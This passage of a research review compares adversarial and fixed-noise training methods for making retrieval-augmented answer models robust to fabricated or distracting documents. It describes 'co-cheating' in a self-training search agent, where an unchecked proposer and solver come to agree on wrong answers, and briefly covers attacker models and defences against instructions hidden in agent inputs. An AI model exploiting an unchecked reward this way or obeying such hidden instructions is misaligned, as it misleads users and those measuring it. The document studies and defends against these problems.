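Competing models can also end up cooperating by accident. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Dr. Zero, a search agent that produces its own training data. A proposer reads a source document and writes a question with an answer. A solver then makes five attempts to find the answer by searching. The proposer earns $(5-k)/4$ if $k$ attempts match its answer, but nothing if none or all of them match. It therefore earns most from questions that are hard but solvable.

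Nobody checks the proposer's answers. If it misreads a page and writes that Boba Fett owned the Falcon, at first none of the solver's attempts match that answer, and the proposer earns nothing. But if the solver trains on the answer, it may repeat the mistake on a later question from the same page, which then looks hard but solvable even though its answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues call this *co-cheating*, though the term doesn't imply intent.

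In a check of saved training data, GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from each source and could settle about 86% of cases. Between rounds 1 and 3, the share of comparisons in which both sides agreed on a wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

Their remedy, CrossFit, splits the source documents into two halves. Two extra solvers each train on one half and score questions from the other, so no solver scores questions from a page whose errors it has learned. To isolate the effect, they replayed the same 3,000 questions with different scoring solvers. The table gives the percentage of false agreement.

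| Solver that scores the questions | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The main solver | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| A separate solver trained on the same sources | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| A separate solver, questions split at random | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| A separate solver, sources split | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This is strong evidence that shared sources cause the problem, since adding a second solver alone does nothing. In full training runs, where the questions also change, CrossFit lowered false agreement to 3.0% and 3.7%. The average score on seven question collections rose by more than 8 points over Dr. Zero, which had gained less than 2 over the untrained model. That is a surprisingly large benefit from removing a few points of false agreement, and the paper doesn't report repeating the full runs. Checking each answer by majority vote, with three samples that saw the source and three that didn't, lowered false agreement only to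 5.7% and 7.2%. It increased compute by about 90%, compared with 72 to 79% for CrossFit.

ATM is largely protected from co-cheating because its correct answers come from existing datasets. An attacker earns a reward when it causes the answer model to give a false answer, but the answer model earns nothing for that answer. The risk would return if someone extended ATM to questions and answers written by the models.

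### What each remedy acts on

Except for CrossFit, the common remedies have little direct evidence behind them in RAG. Several have been used in RAG or search systems, but almost always in combination with other techniques.

| Remedy | Acts on | Used in | Tested separately in RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tuning | Starting point | ATM, AR2, CARL | No |
| Alternating updates | Order of training | AR2, ATM in part | No |
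| Limit on drift | Distance from a reference model | ATM's attacker | No |
| Separate scoring | Source of the reward | CrossFit | Yes |
| Replay of old attacks | Memory | Safety training | No |
| Clean data | Training mixture | RAAT, RetRobust | Not with a trained attacker |
| Held-out attacker | When to stop | No known RAG method | No |

Before the adversarial rounds, ATM tunes its answer model but only prompts its attacker. Safety researchers often tune the attacker first instead. *CoER* (2026) defends agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. It first fine-tunes its attacker on successful attacks written by stronger models, because an untrained attacker succeeds too rarely to learn from its rewards. ATM's attacker might also benefit from initial tuning, since some of its first fabrications revealed the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues never ran the adversarial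 rounds without first tuning the answer model, so the effect of that tuning on stability is unknown.

Alternating updates have the clearest mathematical support, and most GAN training uses them. In ATM's printed algorithm, each model trains against the other's old version, which is the simultaneous rule in the $xy$ game, although ATM seems to alternate. AR2 does alternate, because it rebuilds its search index before the ranker trains. ATM could do the same by having the updated attacker rewrite its fabrications, but this would require more generation. With only three rounds, the difference may be small.

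A limit on drift works like the penalty in the $xy$ game, where the spiral turns inwards once $c$ exceeds the step size. If the penalty pulls the attacker towards a habit $y_0$ instead of zero, it also moves the solution to $y=0$ and $x=-cy_0$. The answer model then keeps a lasting bias against the reference attacker's style, which could be a handicap against other writers. ATM uses this kind of limit for its attacker but doesn't report varying its strength. ATM's consistency term is different because it compares the answer model with its own current predictions, which can also drift.

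The evidence for replay comes from outside RAG. In the grant experiment, a third of the judge's training examples were old texts and the real texts paired with them, drawn from the last 500 batches. Bou and colleagues also computed rewards from a moving average of the judge's parameters in the same run, so we can't be certain that replay caused the judge's good memory, although it is the more obvious cause. The average mostly covers the last few hundred updates. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) warns that averaging over a whole run can produce a meaningless model in GAN training.

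Other methods choose which attacks to replay. *COPA* (2026), another defence against hidden instructions, stores attacks by type and favours those that the defender handles least reliably. Yu and colleagues count the successes $s$ and failures $f$ of each stored attack and estimate its success rate as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. An attack with one success and one failure gets 0.5 and stays in the store, so one lucky refusal can't remove it. They also shrink the counts every round, because old results are weak evidence about a defender that has since changed.

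If replay shows the answer model an old fabrication with the same question, the model may resist it by remembering the answer. Keeping the old attackers and having them write fabrications for new questions would avoid this. *CoER* similarly trains against both earlier opponents and the current one.

Clean data should keep the model from learning to discount good documents. *Learning to Act under Noise* found that mixing clean and noisy attempts helped most, but its agents used tools and had no trained attacker. In ATM's adversarial rounds, clean document lists enter only through the consistency term. The run that set this term's weight to 0 therefore had no clean lists, and part of the gain at 0.1 or 0.2 may come from having them. Training with ordinary answer loss on a mixture of clean and attacked lists would show how large that part is.

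The remaining choice is when to stop training. The attacker's success rate is a poor guide because it changes with both models, so the natural test is a set of fabrications from a model that took no part in training. *CoDeL* (2026) tests its finished defender on unfamiliar attacks but doesn't use the results to decide when training ends. In one set, 8.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.9% for the best alternative. ATM's results suggest that fabrications from one outside model wouldn't be enough. On Natural Questions, its exact match peaks in round 2 against fabrications from Mixtral 8x7B but in round 3 against those from Llama 3 70B. On PopQA, which it never trained on, it peaks in round 1. A safer rule would average over several outside models and some clean lists, using questions kept apart from the final test.

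## What an adversary adds over fixed noise

Adversarial training usually trains the model on more kinds of noise than ordinary fine-tuning does, and an adversary selects that noise according to the model's mistakes. Adding variety to a training set doesn't require an adversary, so the effort of keeping an attacker and an answer model in balance is justified only if this selection has a clear benefit over equally varied noise chosen in advance.

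### RAAT against simpler fine-tuning

Fang and colleagues compared RAAT with four simpler ways of fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. Three use one context per question: the golden passage, a RetRobust draw, or the top two search results. The fourth trains on all four of RAAT's versions of every question. The table gives F1 in each test condition, then the averages.

| Training contexts | Golden only | + irrelevant | + relevant | + counterfactual | Average F1 | Average EM |
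|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden passage | 80.31 | 79.33 | 73.26 | 73.08 | 76.50 | 69.62 |
| RetRobust draw | 80.10 | 79.25 | 74.81 | 75.46 | 77.41 | 70.88 |
| Top two search results | 80.04 | 81.09 | 75.99 | 73.10 | 77.55 | 70.74 |
| All four versions | 85.47 | 85.27 | 83.07 | 83.25 | 84.27 | 79.73 |
| RAAT | 87.15 | 86.80 | 85.14 | 86.29 | 86.35 | 82.23 |

Training on all four versions raises average F1 by 6.86 points over RetRobust, and RAAT's full method adds another 2.08, so about three quarters of RAAT's lead comes from training without an adversary.

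The remaining 2.08 points include the effect of the classification loss, which is unrelated to choosing the hardest context. RAAT's lead over training on all four versions falls to 1.59 points without that loss and to 1.36 without the gap penalty. Fang and colleagues never removed both at once, which would have isolated the effect of choosing the hardest context. If the effects of the loss and the penalty are additive, choosing the hardest context adds about 0.9 points.

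The 6.86 points are also a doubtful measure of variety, because most of the gain appears without any noise: F1 rises by 5.37 points with the golden passage alone. The three methods with one context per question all score between 80.0 and 80.3 in that condition, although they trained on different passages, so the kind of noise used in training seems to have little effect on performance without noise. The fourth method also gives the model four times as many training examples, which would mean 36,000 updates instead of 9,000 at one example per update and two epochs. Training on 18,000 different questions with one context each would test whether the number of examples explains the gain, and the filtered collections hold about 94,000 training questions.

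RAAT doesn't fit this explanation well, because it made only 9,000 updates and still did best on clean contexts. The model may learn more from each RAAT update because the update draws on four contexts. Alternatively, the simpler methods may have run with less suitable settings, since the paper lists a learning rate and number of epochs only for RAAT. The second possibility deserves some weight, because when Ding and colleagues trained their own baselines on Llama 2 7B, RAAT's average score was slightly lower than that of training on a randomly chosen search result.

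Robustness can also be measured by how far the score falls when noise accompanies the golden passage. Averaged over the three kinds of noise, F1 falls by 3.6 points after RetRobust, 1.6 after training on all four versions and 1.1 after RAAT. Exact match, however, falls less after training on all four versions (0.6 points) than after RAAT (1.1 points). RAAT's lead over training on all four versions in exact match is largest, at 2.9 points, when the context contains no noise. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from better reading or better-formatted answers than from greater resistance to noise.

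### Controls that the comparison lacks

The most useful missing run would replace the highest of the four answer losses in RAAT's objective with their average, while keeping the gap penalty, the classification loss, the learning rate and the number of updates the same. Any difference from RAAT would then come from favouring the hardest context. Comparing RAAT with the existing run on all four versions can't isolate this effect, because that run also lacks both extra losses and probably makes four times as many updates.

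The mismatch could favour either method, since more updates can help a model learn or make it overfit 4,500 questions. The methods differ less in computation than in number of updates, because RAAT also processes all four versions. A fair comparison would match the number of updates in one run and the total computation in another.

Researchers run such controls elsewhere. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tests whether models learn deductive reasoning better when they see easy problems first. It uses the same batch size, number of gradient updates and number of examples per epoch for every ordering it compares, so a difference in results can be attributed to the ordering rather than to extra training.

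Fang and colleagues also do not report how their results vary across random seeds. The choice of test questions alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 2.5 points in exact match, or about 75 of the 3,000 questions. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of the questions, the sampling error would be about 0.6 points in each condition. But this calculation leaves out variation between training runs. A second run of either model might score a point higher or lower, a change about as large as the 0.9 points estimated for the plain maximum.

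### What ATM's rounds can separate

ATM has a similar problem, but with rounds of training instead of versions of a question. If round 1 uses an untrained attacker, as in Zhu and colleagues' published algorithm, it is effectively fixed-noise training. The rise in exact match on Natural Questions from 49.53 to 54.21 in round 2 then combines the effect of a trained attacker with the effects of more training and fresh documents.

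To separate these causes, Zhu and colleagues could train three copies of the round 1 answer model for the same number of updates. The first would train on the round 1 fabrications again, the second on new fabrications from the untrained attacker, and the third on fabrications from the trained attacker. Comparing the first two would measure the value of fresh documents, and comparing the last two would measure the value of training the attacker.

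If the program instead updates the attacker before using its fabrications, as the paper's text suggests, the same three copies would have to start from the model after initial tuning.

The runs with other weights on the consistency term provide some indirect evidence. The table shows the change in exact match in each round, first at the default weight of 0.2 and then averaged over the four weights Zhu and colleagues tried.

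| Test questions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +3.3 / +2.1 | +4.7 / +1.4 | −0.5 / −0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 0.0 / −0.5 | +1.9 / +1.6 | −1.6 / −1.3 |
| WebQuestions | +1.6 / +0.6 | +0.8 / −0.4 | +0.1 / −0.1 |

The gain of 4.7 points is the largest round 2 change among the twelve combinations of weight and dataset. Averaged over all twelve, round 1 adds 0.7 points and round 2 adds 0.9, so a round with the trained attacker did about as well as a round with the untrained one. TriviaQA is the exception, since round 2 helped more than round 1 at every weight. If second rounds normally add less than first rounds, equal gains would be slight evidence that training the attacker helps. However, some of the weights work badly, and the averages count them equally with the default.

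Round 3 matters most for the claim that the attacker should keep adapting to the answer model. In the printed order, the round 2 attacker has trained only against the answer model from before the adversarial rounds. Round 3 is the first to use an attacker that has adapted to an answer model already trained to resist fabrications, and exact match falls by an average of 0.7 points. Overfitting could hide a benefit by that stage, but ATM's results give some support to training an attacker once and almost none to retraining it.

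### Hard passages chosen before training

*The Distracting Effect*, by Amiraz and colleagues, tests an option between ordinary fixed noise and an adversary that reacts to the model. They collect the most misleading passages they can find, put them in a training set that stays fixed, and fine-tune as usual.

Scoring the passages takes little compute. The distracting effect depends on how likely a model is to refuse to answer from a passage, and Amiraz and colleagues use only the probability of the refusal's first token, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. They use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, because a model that ignores the instruction to refuse will have high scores for every passage. Falcon 3 3B, one of their seven models, often ignored that instruction.

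The candidates come from ordinary search, from the answer-skewed retriever, and from both with a reranker added. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes four more kinds of passage. For the question of who owned the *Star Wars* ship before Han Solo, they might look like these invented examples:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Related topic | Han Solo flies the Millennium Falcon. Boba Fett flies a ship called Slave I. |
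| Hypothetical | In an early draft, Han Solo won the ship from Boba Fett. |
| Negation | Contrary to popular belief, Han Solo didn't win the ship from Boba Fett. |
| Uncertain statement | Han Solo may have won the ship from Boba Fett, but nobody is sure. |

Among the written passages, those with uncertain statements distracted models most on average, and those on related topics distracted them least. Search with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but another method did better for about 48% of questions. A mixture of methods therefore finds harder noise than search alone.

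The scores also predict how much a passage lowers accuracy when the right answer is in the context. Across the seven models, placing a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 beside the golden passage lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 5.9 to 11.5 points. A passage below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Even Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.9 points when the passage scored above 0.8.

For the training experiment, Amiraz and colleagues took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each one five passages in random order. They built three versions of the set:

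- *Retrieved* uses the top five search results.
- *Reranked* uses the top five after a reranker has reordered the results.
- *Hard* uses one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones for half the questions, and the five most distracting ones, with no relevant passage, for the other half.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on each set for three epochs, updating a small number of added parameters. The test lists mix the same three kinds equally and are drawn from other questions in Natural Questions and from three collections the models hadn't trained on. Each cell below gives accuracy first on lists without a relevant passage and then on lists with one.

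| Model and test questions | Untuned | Retrieved | Reranked | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 15.2 / 51.4 | 13.3 / 57.1 | 11.5 / 56.5 | 21.4 / 55.6 |
| 3B, PopQA | 8.4 / 55.7 | 8.8 / 62.6 | 9.6 / 60.3 | 14.9 / 63.6 |
| 3B, TriviaQA | 38.0 / 79.2 | 36.9 / 79.4 | 33.3 / 76.7 | 54.1 / 82.3 |
| 3B, WebQA | 21.4 / 54.4 | 20.7 / 55.1 | 20.3 / 54.1 | 35.0 / 58.7 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | 12.8 / 56.7 | 21.0 / 62.4 | 19.9 / 63.2 | 32.0 / 59.8 |
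| 8B, PopQA | 8.7 / 61.3 | 16.6 / 73.2 | 18.0 / 75.1 | 21.6 / 71.2 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 39.8 / 86.4 | 56.8 / 87.1 | 58.4 / 87.5 | 68.9 / 87.0 |
| 8B, WebQA | 19.0 / 53.8 | 28.4 / 59.9 | 30.4 / 59.6 | 36.8 / 59.7 |

When the list contains no answer, accuracy is always highest after hard training, by 3.6 to 17.2 points over the better of the two other training sets. When the list contains the answer, hard training helps the smaller model on three of the four collections but usually makes the larger model a little worse. Overall accuracy is significantly higher after hard training in seven of the eight rows. The exception is the larger model on PopQA, where training on reranked lists gives slightly higher accuracy. The significance test accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

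### Hard noise or missing answers

These results are weaker support for hard noise than they look, because the hard set also has more lists without a relevant passage. At least half of its lists lack one by design. The published accuracies imply that only about 21% of the ordinary test lists for Natural Questions lack one, and the ordinary training lists come from the same search pipeline. Hard training therefore also gives the model far more practice at answering from memory, the skill tested by lists without an answer. Training on a set in which half the lists are ordinary search results that lack the answer would show how much this practice contributes by itself.

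The cleanest evidence comes from test lists that contain both the answer and hard distractors, because memory matters less there. For the 3B model, hard training beats the better alternative by 6.2 points on Natural Questions, 7.2 on PopQA and 6.1 on TriviaQA. For the 8B model, the differences are +1.9, −0.7 and +3.0. The same methods produced the training and test distractors, but even allowing for that, hard noise does seem to teach the smaller model to resist distraction. The benefit to the larger model is much less certain.

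It also lowers accuracy on ordinary search results. The next table gives overall accuracy on Natural Questions after training on the retrieved, reranked and hard sets, in that order.

| Test lists | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 50.4, 49.3, 46.7 | 54.9, 53.6, 51.8 |
| Reranked | 49.6, 50.5, 46.0 | 54.4, 55.9, 50.8 |
| Hard | 31.3, 29.2, 39.2 | 39.1, 39.1, 47.6 |

Hard training gives worse results on both kinds of ordinary list, but its gains on the hard lists make up for this. On the other three collections, the 8B model never did better on ordinary lists after hard training than after the best alternative, though the 3B model did on TriviaQA and WebQA. The value of hard training for the 8B model therefore depends on how often a deployed system would encounter lists as bad as the hard ones, which made up a third of this test.

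### Would the hard passages stay hard?

Amiraz and colleagues did not test an adaptive version. They found that the same passages tend to distract different models, which suggests that choosing the passages once may be enough. But this finding concerns how passages rank by how distracting they are, and a passage can keep its rank while losing most of its distracting effect.

In one of their examples, the question is which film contains the song "On the Road Again". A written passage mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* and calls the connection a misconception. Its distracting effect is 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.31 for the 8B model and 0.04 for the 70B model. In another example, a retrieved passage about when the cartoon *One Piece* aired scores 1.0 for all seven models. If fine-tuning changes a model in somewhat the same way as increasing its size does, passages like the first would stop being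 useful partway through training, while passages like the second would remain useful.

An adaptive version would be easy to build. Before each epoch, the current model would rescore a stored pool of candidates, and the most distracting ones would go into the lists. With 50 candidates per question, rescoring all 800 questions would take 40,000 short forward passes and require no new text. Comparing this version with the fixed hard set, at the same share of lists without an answer, would measure fairly directly how much it helps to adapt the noise to the model.

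### Evidence from other tasks

Mathematics problems allow researchers to add hard noise without removing the information needed for the answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to generate each word problem from a graph of quantities and add irrelevant quantities without changing the solution. For a two-step problem, the light setting adds at most two irrelevant quantities and the hard setting adds at least five. Models trained with strong distractors did better at various levels of distraction, including on problems outside the training distribution. Since every problem remained solvable from its text, practice at recalling missing facts can't explain the gain. But the distractors were hard because there were many of them, and nobody selected them against a particular model.

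By contrast, *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) concludes that in reinforcement learning, models learn most from problems of intermediate difficulty. It compared training on a uniform mixture of all difficulties with training on only the easiest or only the hardest problems. Early in training, the reward rose fastest on the easiest problems and stayed below 0.2 on both the hardest problems and the mixture. The paper's method adjusts the difficulty as the model improves.

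The two findings are compatible. In supervised fine-tuning, as in RAAT and ATM, the model trains on the correct answer even if its own answer would have been wrong. In reinforcement learning, it learns from a hard problem only if at least one of its attempts succeeds. Adapting the difficulty should therefore matter more for search agents than for answer models that read one list. The measured benefit for agents is small so far. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, raising the difficulty as the agent improved added 1.5 points over using noise of fixed difficulty.

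Training can also get harder over time without an adversary. *RAG-RL* (2025) defines the difficulty of a training example by the number of distracting documents beside the golden ones, from at most one up to everything the search returned, and compares curricula built on that scale. Such a schedule is set before training and ignores the model's current mistakes. If it worked as well as an adversary that used the same documents, the adversary's success would be explained by when it made training harder rather than by its knowledge of the model.

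An experimenter could run a similar check on RAAT and ATM by saving every context the adversary chose, shuffling them, and training a new model on them for the same number of updates. The noise would be the same, but its order would no longer depend on what the first model was weak against at the time. If the new model did as well as the first, the adversary would still be useful for producing a good fixed dataset, which others could reuse without running an adversary themselves.

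## Transfer to other writers, datasets and stronger models

ATM's main test is close to its training conditions. The answer model trained on questions from all three datasets used in the test. Mixtral 8x7B wrote the fabricated test documents, and the attacker was based on Mistral 7B, from the same developer. A deployed system would face false documents from unknown writers and questions from no particular dataset, and it would probably use a newer model than Llama 2.

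### Fabrications from other models

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with fabrications from two other models, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. Each cell lists the exact-match scores for RetRobust, ATM before the first adversarial round, and ATM after the third round, in that order.

| Test questions | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.26 / 46.26 / 53.74 | 53.49 / 48.01 / 54.27 | 49.14 / 41.36 / 46.34 |
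| TriviaQA | 58.39 / 57.81 / 58.15 | 59.74 / 58.96 / 60.36 | 50.19 / 47.20 / 52.69 |
| WebQuestions | 38.05 / 44.93 / 47.35 | 42.70 / 43.90 / 44.05 | 37.96 / 42.67 / 43.80 |

The improvement from ATM's adversarial rounds carries over well to fabrications written by other models. Averaged over the three collections, it is 3.4 points against the default fabrications, 2.6 against those from the larger Mixtral and 3.9 against those from Llama 3 70B. The gain didn't shrink when the writer came from a company other than Mistral, which suggests that the answer model learned more than how to spot the writing style of Mistral's models.

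ATM's lead over RetRobust carries over less well. On Natural Questions, ATM leads by 6.5 points of exact match with the default fabrications and by 0.8 with those from the larger Mixtral, but it trails by 2.8 points, about 100 of the 3,610 questions, with those from Llama 3 70B. The 0.8-point lead is doubtful, because RetRobust is ahead on F1 and on the looser score with the same Mixtral fabrications. On TriviaQA, ATM leads with both new writers. On WebQuestions with Llama 3's fabrications, it leads by 5.8 points of exact match, but the two models are nearly tied on the looser score, at 45.23 and 45.31.

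Much of the change on Natural Questions comes from the baselines doing better. When Mixtral 8x22B writes the fabricated documents instead of a smaller model from the same family, RetRobust gains 6 points and Self-RAG 13, while ATM stays about level. A bigger model evidently doesn't always write more misleading documents. Mixtral 8x22B may also have put the correct answer into some of its fabrications, which would make the test easier, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often any of the writers did this.

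RetRobust and Self-RAG have nearly twice as many parameters as ATM, which makes ATM's wins more impressive and its loss on Natural Questions easier to excuse. But ATM was trained on far more questions than RetRobust. These tests also leave out RAAT, which is the same size as ATM and is the only other adversarial method in the main comparison.

### Questions from an unseen dataset

PopQA, the collection about obscure subjects, played no part in ATM's training. The test lists again contain five search results and five fabrications.

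| Model | Exact match | Looser score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAR 7B | 38.75 | 40.24 | 42.58 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 18.76 | 45.04 | 21.92 |
| RetRobust 13B | 37.69 | 48.34 | 50.76 |
| ATM 7B, initial tuning only | 34.09 | 42.50 | 44.69 |
| ATM 7B, round 1 | 42.06 | 51.42 | 54.05 |
| ATM 7B, round 2 | 37.62 | 46.11 | 48.57 |
| ATM 7B, round 3 | 40.15 | 48.92 | 52.13 |

After every adversarial round, the model scores between 3.5 and 8 points higher on exact match than it did after initial tuning, which is good evidence that the training teaches something general. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that ATM beats the other methods here, which is true after rounds 1 and 3 but not after round 2. Anyone who used Natural Questions results to decide when to stop would have picked round 2, and that model trails RetRobust on all three measures.

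The first round gave the best result on PopQA. If the code follows the printed algorithm, that round's fabrications came from an attacker that was prompted but not yet trained, so training the attacker brought no visible benefit there over prompting alone.

In round 2, scores rise by 4.7 points on Natural Questions and fall by 4.4 on PopQA. One possible explanation is that the answer model relies increasingly on facts from its training questions, which are of little use for PopQA's obscure subjects. But round 3 reverses both changes, and each round was run only once, so the swings may be mostly chance.

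Self-RAG's exact match is only 18.76, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that its self-reflection adds noise to the answers. But on the looser metric, it scores higher than ATM does after initial tuning, so it often found the answer and then wrote too much around it.

ATM's performance declines more smoothly as the test replaces more search results with fabrications, and this is clearest after rounds 2 and 3. The test would have measured resistance to fabrications more directly if it had added them to a full list of search results, as ATM's training does.

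### Does adversarial training still help newer models?

Ding and colleagues asked whether complicated robust training is still worthwhile once the underlying model improves. They trained and tested answer models on HotpotQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. At test time, each model read the top five search results, with nothing false added. The table gives exact match averaged over the four datasets. V-REx is the method with a variance penalty. Ding and colleagues report no RAAT scores for the Qwen models.

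| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
| Golden passage | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Random search result | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | – | – |
| V-REx | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

They conclude that complex training helps less as models get stronger. The Llama results seem to support this, because V-REx scores 5.7 points higher than training on a random search result with Llama 2, but 1.4 points lower with Llama 3. RAAT fits the claim less well, because it was already 0.4 points behind training on a random search result with Llama 2, and is 4.0 points behind with Llama 3.

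The Qwen results don't support the trend. V-REx trails the random search result by 1.7 points on the older model and by 0.2 on the newer one, whereas the theory predicts more benefit for the older one. RetRobust narrowly scores highest on both Qwen models.

The evidence that V-REx's benefit declines therefore comes mainly from its result with Llama 2, and that result is strange. V-REx scores almost the same on Llama 2 as on Llama 3, while the other three kinds of training in the table gain between 3.7 and 7.2 points from the newer model. Either V-REx makes up for nearly everything Llama 2 lacks, or that run differed in some other way.

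A transfer test in the same paper makes the first explanation less likely. Ding and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA alone and then tested them on the other three collections. With Llama 2, the weaker model, V-REx beat the random search result by 3.4 points on HotpotQA, but this advantage did not carry over to the other collections, where the two methods averaged 40.6 and 40.7.

The paper also includes models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only with simple choices of training document. Some of its exact-match scores on Natural Questions are these:

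| Model | RetRobust | Top search result | Golden passage | Random search result | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.16 | 18.00 | 19.32 | 16.27 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.46 | 29.86 | 30.08 | 29.34 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.99 | 39.87 | 38.86 | 39.95 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.84 | 46.05 | 44.80 | 43.71 | 2.34 |

The last column doesn't shrink steadily with model size, as it would if the training documents stopped mattering for strong models. It falls sharply between the two smallest models, rises slightly for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and is larger still for Llama 3 70B. These are small differences between single runs, so the safest reading is that all four choices work about equally well from 3 billion parameters upwards. Nobody in this study trained a model above 8 billion parameters with an adversarial loss or V-REx, so the table can't show how much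 either would help larger models.

Ding and colleagues suggest that strong models need less training partly because their confidence better matches whether they are right. They measure confidence as the average probability of the words in an answer. On HotpotQA, the untuned Llama 2 was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, by 2 percentage points, whereas the untuned Llama 3 was more confident in its right ones, by 6. Llama 3 did better without any robust training, as they argue, but it still had plenty of room for improvement. Training with V-REx widened its gap to 15 points, compared with 13 after training on a random search result.

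Most of these objections don't change the practical advice. For a model like Llama 3 8B that reads ordinary search results, training with just the top search result worked best in this study, beating RAAT by about 5 points, and was among the simplest methods. The study doesn't show whether this advice holds for deliberate falsehoods, because none of its test lists contained fabricated documents. It also describes ATM, the method designed for such documents, but doesn't run it.

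### A second test of RAAT on Llama 3

*CL-RAG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrained RAAT on Llama 3 8B as a baseline for its own method, a fixed curriculum of three stages. In the first stage, each list of documents contains a golden document and a rewritten version of it. The second uses ordinary search results, and the third replaces one result with an irrelevant or counterfactual document. The curriculum has no adversary, and the order of its stages doesn't depend on the model's mistakes.

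Every test question came with five search results. In one further test, one of the five was replaced with a document from another question's search, and in another, one was rewritten with false facts. The scores are exact match, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA.

| Training | Search results | One irrelevant | One counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.89 | 44.10 | 44.32 |
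| RAAT | 41.04 | 39.17 | 39.27 |
| Golden document added | 50.94 | 49.36 | 48.25 |
| Top five search results | 55.66 | 53.48 | 53.63 |
| RetRobust | 55.90 | 53.85 | 54.16 |
| Three-stage curriculum | 58.08 | 56.17 | 56.21 |

RAAT made the model worse than no training. It didn't help with the noise it trains against, since the counterfactual document lowered the RAAT model's score by 1.8 points and the untuned model's by 1.6. RAAT's F1 was 9.3 points below the untuned model's, a larger gap than in exact match, so a change in answer length is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

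Wang and colleagues blame the golden passage in every RAAT context. A model trained this way learns to extract an answer that is always there, but real search results often don't contain one. This must be part of the explanation, and it is consistent with what RAG-Bench leaves out. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the model in the third row of the table was also trained with a golden document in every list, and it gained 5 points over the untuned one.

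Two other differences could explain the rest. RAAT trains on contexts of one or two passages, while the test lists contain five. Wang and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, including a learning rate 20 times the one Fang and colleagues chose for RAAT. They updated only a small set of added parameters, which usually calls for a higher rate, so the setting isn't necessarily wrong. But a method with a doubled loss and a squared penalty may need its own learning rate.

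Other results suggest that this run understates how well RAAT works. In Ding and colleagues' test, RAAT raised the exact match of the same Llama 3 model by 9.5 points, though from a lower starting point and partly on other questions. In the CARL experiments, RAAT with Llama 2 came within 1.6 points of the newer method. But in both Llama 3 studies, RAAT does worse than ordinary fine-tuning on search results, by 4 points in one and almost 15 in the other.

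RAAT's restriction to golden contexts makes its selection rule work, but it also seems to be a large part of why the result transfers poorly. Adding ordinary search results to the contexts that RAAT chooses from, the natural way to fix this, would include some that contain no answer, and the selection rule would keep picking them.

The counterfactual test is mild, too. Wang and colleagues rewrote a randomly chosen search result, which may not have contained the answer, so many of the false facts were probably irrelevant to the question. An irrelevant document hurt their untuned model about as much as a counterfactual one. Tu and colleagues instead built each false document around a wrong answer, and found in preliminary tests for RbFT that such documents harmed an ordinary RAG system more than any other defect they tried.

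### Later comparisons

Newer papers often use fixed-noise methods as baselines. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) has two baselines that fine-tune the answer model, RetRobust and InstructRAG. In InstructRAG, the model first writes its own explanations of how the correct answer follows from noisy documents, then trains on them. InstructRAG averaged 60.08 over seven scores, and RetRobust averaged 56.06. The 4-point gain from adding explanations is about as large as the gains from ATM's adversarial rounds, although the models and tests differ.

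No later study seems to have retrained ATM on a newer model, perhaps because it requires training two models in turn. Every published figure for ATM therefore comes from its developers and was measured on a Llama 2 answer model released in 2023.

### Misleading documents and untrained models

Current models do not resist false documents, at least when no other document contradicts the false one, so adversarial training still has a problem to address. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli et al., 2025) tested language models on health questions, an area where developers have put particular effort into making models resist misinformation. The questions came from two public test collections in which experts had marked documents as helpful or harmful. A language model created the adversarial documents by rewriting helpful ones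 to be misleading, for instance by inverting a claim or adding false evidence.

Amirshahi and colleagues gave the documents directly to the models, so the results don't depend on a search system. They also varied whether the questions were neutral, presupposed the truth or presupposed the opposite. Adversarial documents substantially reduced agreement with the correct answer, but much less when the context also included helpful evidence. The models resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to the training that models receive before release.

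RAAT trains models only with helpful evidence present, and that evidence already helps models without special training do comparatively well. Even then, highly distracting passages lowered the accuracy of even the largest model that Amiraz and colleagues tested. But accuracy falls more when false documents displace the true ones, and the model has to answer from memory or decline. ATM's attacked lists include some such cases, though its training never rewards declining.

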